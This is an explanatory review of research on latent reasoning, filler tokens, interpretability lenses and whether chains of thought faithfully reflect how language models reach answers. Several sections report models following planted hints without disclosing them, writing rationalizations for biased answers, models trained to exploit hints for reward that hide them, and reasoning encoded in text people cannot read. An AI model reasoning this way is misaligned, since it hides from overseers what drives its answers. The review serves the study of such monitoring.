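In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the question about Kevin's favorite programming language combined an invented fact with a natural one. The fine-tuned models failed when both facts were invented. So a model may be able to state each of two facts without being able to chain them in a forward pass. Perhaps a fact that occurs often in the training text becomes available at more layers than one learned from a few fine-tuning examples, though this is only a guess.

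Training can extend the chains that models complete without writing them down. According to Pan and colleagues, the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, but much less is needed if the model learns short chains first. They also describe a small transformer that learned to find paths through a tree. It worked backward from the goal, climbing one level per layer, so its number of layers limited how far it could go. It used some token positions as working memory for parts of the path that it computed in parallel.

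The limit on depth also shows up in arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave models problems with five to seven nested operations and did not let them write any working. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, scored close to 0% on these problems but multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. Multiplication takes many small operations, but most of them can run in parallel, whereas each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. The comparison isn't controlled. A product of up to eight digits takes several tokens to write, which gives the model a few extra passes, and the two kinds of problem may not be equally common in its training data. Still, one would expect this gap from a network that is much wider than it is deep.

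### Gains from meaningless tokens

Meaningless filler tokens might help a model that needs more computation before it answers. Early results, including those of Wei and colleagues, were negative. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly, but they rightly warned against extrapolating this to larger models.

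Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models from Chinese companies. After each question they inserted a row of dots, a count from 1 upward or a run of letters, and then prompted for the answer. The prompt also included five examples with the same kind of filler. They used four kinds of question:

- The age at which Mozart died, plus 93.
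- The atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon.
- The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- A small system of equations with nonsense names, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, where the model must find 3da − 79.

| Kind of question | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
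| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters helped about equally. Scrambled sequences helped less, and very long fillers brought no further gain or even did harm. Filler before the question did not help at all. This makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because positions before the question can't attend to text that comes after them.

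Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers suppressed its chain of thought, raising its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model also did better when it wrote the filler itself. When the researchers told it not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

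Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had earlier found similar gains in commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt contained a count to 300. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question can help in the same way. Repetition has one advantage over dots, because a model processes each word using only the text up to that point, and by the start of the second copy that text includes the whole question.

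Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on arithmetic, multiplication and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points, but the gains depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic. In multiplication, the fillers that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples were the most useful when it had ten.

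Some of their results suggest that a model can score better with filler such as dots without using it to reason about the question. In one multiplication experiment, they prevented the filler positions from reading anything before them, and the gain remained. Those positions could not have been computing anything about the numbers being multiplied, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing what later positions attended to. Filler can also disrupt the model's behavior. Lists of animals or colors cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero, and the drop coincided with long outputs that ignored the answer format.

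### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they examined the hidden states at the dots. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens that state makes most likely. In the sums of two facts, the first number was most readable over the first few dots and the second over later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. For tungsten and carbon, the order would be 74, 6, 80. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the total was missing, which means the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

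DeepSeek V3's attention also shifted when filler was added. Without filler, the position that produces the answer placed up to 15.8% of its attention on the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and when the filler was 100 dots, 18% went to the dots. The dot positions, in turn, attended to the question.

To test whether the answer depended on the dots, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced the information stored at its dots with the information stored at the other question's dots. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model wrote that answer in 13% of cases. With the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, but the model wrote it only 6% of the time. The dots therefore carry information that the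 model uses, but they usually don't decide the answer on their own.

For the sums of two facts, swapping only the 12 dots where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of swapping all the dots. Swapping the other 41 had little effect.

They also recovered the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. Their procedure collects the tokens that the hidden states favor and uses a second language model to infer from the top 50 what the first was computing. It identified the right values in 82% to 94% of the questions that the first model had answered correctly, depending on the task and the model. The intermediate values in all these tasks are single numbers or names, which makes them unusually easy to read.

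Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation over filler, such as a row of dots, looks more like an ordinary forward pass with more positions to use than like a written derivation. When DeepSeek V3 answered the equations directly, the intermediate quantities appeared in order through successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote its working, each quantity appeared just before it was written in the text. The researchers caution that their conclusion rests on averages from a single task.

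Baherwani and colleagues' conclusion agrees with the theory that filler tokens add width, not depth. The equations form a short chain, so the model has enough layers to work through them and can benefit from the extra width. The researchers also found that filler tokens could not match ordinary written reasoning.

### Unwritten words

Reading a number above a dot works because numbers and names correspond to tokens. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers extended this approach to more abstract content. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a hidden state affects what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

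J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The derivative describes how a small change in the first affects the second. J_ℓ is this derivative averaged over positions and a thousand prompts, so it reflects what a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to write rather than the peculiarities of one text. To read a hidden state, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token.

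In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote the numbers, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence.

The lens detects a set of representations that the researchers call the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a small store of information that many brain processes can read, which one theory in neuroscience uses to explain conscious access. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that much unwritten processing works without word-like intermediate results, though the more demanding kind needs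 them.

The J-space has limited capacity and plays this role only in some of the layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next token. If the more complex unwritten reasoning has to happen in the layers between, the model has fewer layers for it than its total. That may be one reason chains of facts break so soon. It is also a reason for some caution about Liu and colleagues' reading of final answers from very early layers, although they used a different method on much smaller models.

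The lens finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the underlying structure only approximately. If a new way of representing a mathematical problem has no one-word name, for instance, the lens would miss it or show only related words.

### Is the text secondary?

Results like these have led some researchers to regard the written chain as a by-product. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why models do better when they write out their reasoning. The first is that the reasoning takes place in the text itself, so changing the text's content should change the answer. The second is that the reasoning takes place in the hidden states and the text shows only part of it. The third is that extra computation of any kind helps, so meaningless tokens should do nearly as well as meaningful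 ones.

Wang argues that researchers should adopt the second explanation by default. Chains of thought are often inaccurate about what influenced an answer. Researchers can use a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer will be correct before it has written the relevant reasoning. Some experiments have improved a model's reasoning without a chain of thought by adjusting a few internal features. Wang admits that many of these studies changed the amount of computation along with the factor they were meant to test, and calls the position a working hypothesis that further experiments could overturn.

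For short problems, the evidence supports Wang. Replacing Texas with California changed Haiku's answer even though it wrote no intermediate step. In the experiments with dots, swapping the dots' contents also changed the answer while their number stayed the same, which counts against the view that only the amount of computation matters.

The case for unwritten reasoning is much weaker for long problems. All the successes involve a few facts or operations, and models are already unreliable in that range. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 34% of three-hop questions correctly even with filler, and Qwen3.5-397B solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. In a calculation with a hundred dependent steps, the model computes each step in its hidden states, but only the text can carry results from the late layers back to the early ones, so the calculation could not continue without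 it.

Wang partly accepts this, granting that the text may matter more when a task forces the model to state its intermediate results. This exception is large, since it probably covers most of the long mathematical and programming problems that developers train reasoning models to solve, though models that pass vectors instead of words from step to step could narrow it. For ordinary models, a division of labor fits the evidence better than the view that hidden states matter more than text. A forward pass can carry out several inferences in parallel or in a short sequence, and written tokens connect these passes into longer chains.

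Wang also describes the experiment that would give the strongest evidence that the content of the written steps affects the answer. Researchers would change the meaning of one step while keeping the amount of computation the same. If the content matters, the answer should follow the altered step, and meaningless text of equal length should not help as much as the original. Most existing studies don't isolate the effect of content because they also change the length of the chain or the number of attempts.

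## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer but may not cause it. A model may select an answer while processing the question and then write an argument for it, or it may reach the answer through the argument. The text can look the same in both cases.

Researchers use two main kinds of test to distinguish these cases. Hint tests measure disclosure by putting a known influence into the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it. Text interventions measure dependence by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. A chain can fail to disclose an influence and still determine the answer, and much of the dispute over faithfulness comes from treating disclosure and dependence as one property.

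### Testing with a planted hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Turpin's team reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the order. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

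Many later tests use a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is wrong. Suppose a researcher puts 200 questions with four options each to a model, first without such a hint and then with it, and gets these (invented) counts:

| Answer with the hint | Questions | Chains that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as without the hint | 130 | 15 |
| Changed to the hinted option | 50 | 20 |
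| Changed to some other option | 20 | 5 |

The faithfulness rate is 20/50, or 40%. It leaves out the 130 unchanged answers because nothing suggests that the hint affected them, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention an ineffective hint hasn't omitted a cause of the answer. Dividing all 40 mentions by all 200 questions would give a rate of 20%, which would fall further if the model became better at resisting hints, even if it mentioned every hint it followed.

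The hint may not have caused all 50 changed answers, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. In this example, 20 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original choice nor the hinted one, about ten per option. Perhaps ten of the 50 would therefore have moved to the hinted option anyway. If none of those ten chains mentioned the hint, the share of chains mentioning it among the answers it did change would be 20/40, or 50%.

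A low rate shows that chains leave out something that changed the answer. But Barez and colleagues point out that even a model that mentions the hint every time can write other steps that have no effect on the answer, or leave out influences other than the hint.

### Hints and reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into exam questions and tested whether two reasoning models mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their finding that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little at first, but further training did not raise them more. In another experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than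 2% of cases.

Young then tested 12 open models from nine families on 498 questions, 300 from the general exam benchmark MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of the six kinds of hint only moved the target answer to position A. It rarely worked, so Young excluded it from the main rates. The other five stated the target answer in words, and the model switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of those runs. Young had these cases judged twice, once by Claude Sonnet 4 and once by a keyword search that passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

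| What the hint was | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in a metadata tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

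The keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 43 percentage points on the same chains with the professor hint. The keyword search counted any chain that included the professor's view, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model writes down the professor's view, says it will check independently and then agrees with the professor, its chain would pass the keyword search. It might well fail with Sonnet, because it discloses the hint but not the hint's effect.

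With Sonnet as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. In Young's figures, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with one method and first with the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth. These figures don't support his claim that the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods.

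Absolute rates are even less comparable between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it followed 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a third study cited by Barez and colleagues. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between studies. The only finding common to all three is that the model often follows a hint without mentioning it.

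Someone who reads only the final reply misses much of what is in the trace. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but a simpler explanation is that replies are short summaries and leave out most of the trace anyway.

### Changing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought in four ways to test whether the answer depended on it. Hint tests can't show this because they leave the chain unchanged. The researchers worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains were short, averaging about four sentences.

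In the truncation test, researchers cut each chain of thought before the first sentence and after each sentence, and asked the model to answer at each cut without writing more steps. If the model gives the same answer with none of the steps as with all of them, the steps probably did not produce that answer.

In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the population own at least four. The original chain multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, which was among the options. After 24% was changed to 20%, the model wrote that the answer was 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Here the altered number determined the next step, and the final answer changed.

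The researchers scored each test by roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut or altered the chain. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
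| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions. The model could usually give the same answer to the science questions without writing any steps.

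On the logic questions, the chains changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have turned right answers into wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse. Accuracy gains are therefore an unreliable measure of how much the written steps determine the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) report a related result in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They compared what each step statistically depends on with what it would logically need, and found that mismatches had only a weak and inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

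Lanham's team also replaced the chain with rows of dots, which did not help their model, although some newer models do gain from dots. In the fourth test, another model reworded the beginning of the chain and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against the useful information being in quirks of wording that a reader would miss. The result doesn't rule this out for other models, and Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that a language model can encode reasoning in text in a way that people can't read.

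All these interventions can mislead. If the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the step may still have contributed to the original answer, because the model may have had another way to reach it. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought for √144. The model still answers 12 because it has also memorized the square root. An unchanged answer after a mistake is inserted is ambiguous too, because the model may have ignored the text or read it closely enough to correct the mistake.

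When removing or altering a step changes the answer, the model may have failed because the edited chain is unlike anything it would write, rather than because it needed that step. The television example is convincing because the model went on to calculate 6%, as the altered number implied. A change in the final choice alone would have been much weaker evidence.

### Finding the steps that change the outcome

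One can avoid editing the text by letting the model continue its own chain many times from different points. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this and compared the measured importance of each step with how important it looked. For a step a that follows the text s, they define the step's advantage as

A(s, a) = P(same final answer | s, a) − P(same final answer | s)

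The first term is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from just after the step, and the second is the same probability when the model continues from just before the step. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1.

In one geometry problem, a reasoning model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this changed nothing. Later it wrote a similar sentence, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and found a wrong sign. The probability of its correct final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

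Most of the data come from small Qwen3 models, with their long reasoning mode turned off, answering 180 mathematics problems ten times each. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Larger language models that read the chains and rated each step were poor at finding the consequential ones. Du and colleagues then trained models to find these steps and examined the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated highest. In responses with wrong answers, 55–60% of those top-rated steps were consequential, which is about as many as measurement noise allowed. In responses with correct answers, only 8–16% were, although up to 72% was possible.

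Part of the difference may be trivial, because in responses that went wrong, the model often produced the wrong answer abruptly in the last step, which is easy to spot. The result for correct responses is more interesting, because it means that even a trained reader could seldom tell which sentence had determined the answer. The hidden states contain more information about this than the text does. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to detect chains that earlier benchmarks had labeled unfaithful. With Qwen3, their detector averaged 0.749 across five datasets, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read only the text scored between 0.444 and 0.673.

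Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test. They asked the smallest Qwen3 model, now with its long reasoning mode on, about 100 real anecdotes in which most readers thought the narrator had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. With a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most responses, the hint made the outcome nearly certain before the model wrote its first step.

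But a step with no advantage can still be useful, because advantage shows where a chain could have gone differently and doesn't measure whether the model could have done without the text. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The model has to work out the parts before it can combine them, yet each written part has zero advantage, because if the researchers cut the chain there, the model writes the same thing again. The rows in the table of swapped balls would score zero for the same reason.

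Du and colleagues also found that, with long reasoning turned on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. For these responses, the measurement shows that the model would reliably reach the right answer by writing a chain, but it may need many of the steps in that chain. The measurement doesn't establish their claim that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

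### Does silence about a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought on its own does not explain an answer. They say a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision, though it need not list every internal operation. They think ordinary chains often fail this test because a transformer computes along many paths at once, and a single sequence of text can describe at most one of them. In one of their examples, Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described a different one.

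Their other cases include silent corrections. A model might write that a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 has a hypotenuse of 16, then later use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the error. The 13 cannot have come from the written 16. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint to find that a value of 0.8 would lead to 4, and wrote a derivation containing that value.

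Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation for a method or a safety argument. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that fails a hint test may be incomplete without being false, because any verbal account of a computation spread over thousands of numbers has to leave things out. They tested three small models on questions that require several facts. Hint tests classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful for every combination of model, dataset and hint. Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed.

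In the first test, the researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and for one model and hint it changed 60%. Where the answer changed, the chain had clearly influenced it, although the chain did not mention the hint. In the second test, they trained the model to forget the content of one written step and checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains had at least one step that changed the direct answer when forgotten.

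The forgetting test is weaker evidence for their case than the test with dots. It applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, so the model didn't need to write anything to reach those answers. A pass shows that the model's parameters contain something related to the step that also affects its direct answer, but not that writing the step produced the answer.

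Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model that omits the hint in one chain would mention it in another. They sampled 128 chains per question and kept the n that ended in the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, this figure reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, and stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints in metadata or in visual marks, more chains hardly helped.

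The formula makes some rise inevitable, though they take the rise as a sign that many chains that didn't mention the hint were merely incomplete. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would bring the figure to 89%, even though 87% of the chains would still not mention it. The experiment also doesn't support their suggestion that tight length limits cause the omissions, because it used more chains, not longer ones. Chen and colleagues had found that unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones.

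Their best argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. They report that part of the effect can pass through chains that never mention the hint. This is plausible, because a model that reads a professor's opinion may write a one-sided argument for option C, which then makes C more probable when the model answers. The argument helps produce the answer even though the chain doesn't state why the argument is one-sided.

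Zaman and Srivastava disagree with Barez and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overestimate unfaithfulness. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a hint that changes the answer is a causally important factor, so a chain that omits it is unfaithful even if the rest of the chain is accurate. That standard makes sense for a doctor who wants to know why a system recommended a treatment, but it is the wrong standard for deciding whether a model reasons through its text, because that depends on whether the text affects the answer.

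### When the answer needs the text

A model can follow a hint in a single forward pass, because it only has to copy an option from the prompt. Hint tests therefore mainly measure an influence that doesn't need to pass through the written steps. In contrast, even large models fail at calculations with many dependent steps when they can't write out their work.

Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx, both writing in 2025, for the observation that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. Barez and colleagues largely accept this view for complex tasks, but they warn that a model might rely on its chain to answer one prompt but not the next. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task.

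The text interventions fit this view, since in each comparison the written steps matter more when the task is harder for the model to do without them. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended most on the chain for algebra questions, which their model mostly got wrong without one, and almost not at all for school science questions. Larger models depended less on their chains on most tasks, and models of all sizes depended less on them for easier sums. In Du and colleagues' data, fewer responses to easy problem sets had a consequential step, while responses to hard competition problems almost always had at least one.

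Even when a model needs the written steps to do a calculation, they may leave out other things that affected the answer. A model could write out a long derivation whose starting assumption it chose because of a hint that it never mentions. The intermediate results it writes down are probably more trustworthy than its stated reasons for its choices, since later steps use the results but may never use the reasons.

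An unfaithful chain of thought shows that the text and the computation can differ, but it doesn't show that the model made a leap in reasoning. In the known cases, the model copied an option, added two numbers by parallel lookups, recalled that a triangle with sides of 5 and 12 has a hypotenuse of 13, or worked backward from a given answer. These are simple operations, and none required a new way of seeing the problem.

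When altering a step changes the rest of the calculation accordingly, and the answer changes too, as in the television example, the model depends on its written steps for that task. This is evidence of stepwise computation, but it doesn't show a limit on how much a single step can accomplish. In the geometry problem, the final answer depended on the earlier text, and one step that located a wrong sign still raised the probability of that answer by 42 percentage points.

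## Search and backtracking in chains of thought

In that geometry problem, the model went back over its earlier work and corrected it. A model writes one token after another, so it isn't obvious how it can go back or try several approaches to the same problem. Computer scientists call this kind of exploration search. A searcher tries a move, judges the result, and returns to an earlier position if the move doesn't help. The possible moves form a tree, with the starting position at the root. Either a program outside the model must keep track of this tree, or the model must record it in the text.

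### Search run by an outside program

In the Game of 24, a player must reach 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each move replaces two numbers with one. The first move has six possible pairs and six results for each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first moves. Each is followed by 18 possible second moves, and each of those by 6 possible final moves, which gives 3,888 possible sequences. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) gives a higher figure, nearly 13,000 expressions, from what it calls a cursory calculation.

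An ordinary chain of thought usually follows one of these routes. If it begins with 4 + 9 = 13, it has 10, 13 and 13 left, which cannot make 24, and everything it writes from there is wasted. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had a program manage the alternatives and call the model for two small jobs, proposing moves and rating them. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) describes the procedure, which goes like this for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

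1. The program asks the model for possible next moves. The model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. The program asks the model how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24. The model answers "sure", "likely" or "impossible".
3. The program keeps the promising sets, discards the rest, and asks for moves again. From 6, 9 and 13, the move 13 − 6 = 7 leaves 7 and 9, a dead end. The move 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

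Working through the tree one level at a time like this is breadth-first search. The program can also search depth-first, following one branch until it fails and then returning to the last fork.

Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. They tested it on 100 of the harder games from a ranked list of 1,362. The comparison is uneven because Tree of Thoughts used many more model calls. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it made roughly 280 calls per game, compared with one for the chain of thought. It visited about 70 positions and called the model four times for each, once to propose and three times to rate. But Tree of Thoughts also beat a majority vote among ordinary chains, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain.

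These results are from 2023, but researchers are still developing this kind of search. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) includes a new implementation of Tree of Thoughts and tests it on the same game.

In Tree of Thoughts, the program handles the non-linear part of the work. It stores the positions, selects which to pursue, and can leave a discarded branch out of every later prompt. The model only makes local moves and judgments. Yao and colleagues also defined a move in advance as one arithmetic operation.

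### Search written into a single trace

The same search fits into a line of text:

> I need to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. I try 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, but these can't make 24. I go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13 and try 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Then I try 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, but these can't make 24 either. I go back to 6, 9 and 13 and try 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

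The model backtracks twice in this text, so the positions it describes form a tree, even though it only adds text at the end. To return to an earlier position, it writes that position's numbers again, which it can do because it can attend to all the earlier text.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch on text of this kind. The task was Countdown, a variant of the Game of 24 in which the target number changes. Simple solver programs generated 500,000 searches, of which only 57% reached a correct solution, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The researchers included the failed searches in the training data. The resulting model's accuracy in finding solutions was 25% higher than that of a model trained only on the best route to each answer. After further training, the models solved 36% of previously unsolved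 problems, including some that none of the solver programs could solve.

So a model can run a search without an outside program, and it isn't limited to replaying the searches it learned from. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) later used failed searches to make training data. Its method inserts the next correct intermediate step into a search that missed it, cuts off everything after that point, and lets the model continue. The model thus learns the correct step among the kinds of mistakes it would make itself, which makes the corrected text more like its own.

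### One long chain or many short ones

Another way to explore is parallel sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times independently and the results are then merged. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways of merging them: majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and best-of-n, which takes the answer scored highest by a separate checker, which may be another language model.

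Parallel sampling takes less compute per token, because the compute needed for a chain grows with the square of its length. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens take less compute than one of 10,000. But the ten chains don't share information, so even after one shows that an approach fails, the other nine may still use it.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two approaches on a graph problem. The model gets a list of links in random order, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which one of the two is connected to the start. A long enough chain of thought can always solve this by exploring outward from the start. The researchers proved that, if TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote among chains of fixed length does hardly better than a coin toss on large graphs, even with a polynomial number of chains. The proof's central observation is that running many short chains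 and counting their votes is itself a shallow parallel computation.

For a more exact comparison, they assumed that each written step can look up the neighbors of one point. Suppose the network is two separate paths of L links each, with the start and both destinations at ends of the paths. Then L − 1 lookups are enough to find the answer. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half, and taking a vote over more chains doesn't change that because each chain's answer is a random guess.

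Their main experiment used networks with junctions. At every junction a short path and a long path lead on to the next junction, and a third path is a dead end. A model that can't see ahead has to guess. At the first junction it has three options. At later ones it has four, because it may also turn back along the path it didn't arrive by. With d stages, the chance of guessing the shortest route is therefore

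1 / (3 · 4^(d−1))

For five stages, a single guess has a 1 in 768 chance of being right. Even with a perfect checker, it would take about 530 independent guesses to have a 50% chance that at least one is right.

The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on the task, using the same number of training tokens for each kind of chain. Models trained on shortest routes produced a valid route for 0.0% of five-stage networks. Models trained on routes with the dead ends edited out succeeded on 11.16%, and models trained on complete depth-first searches, including dead ends, succeeded on 100%. When the researchers sampled many chains from the first two kinds of model, the success rate rose about as fast as it would from repeated guessing.

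Three open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they spent many tokens describing their plan, and extra samples helped only after that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once the chains are long enough, adding samples is more efficient than lengthening them further. They claim this result only for problems where every step depends on the last.

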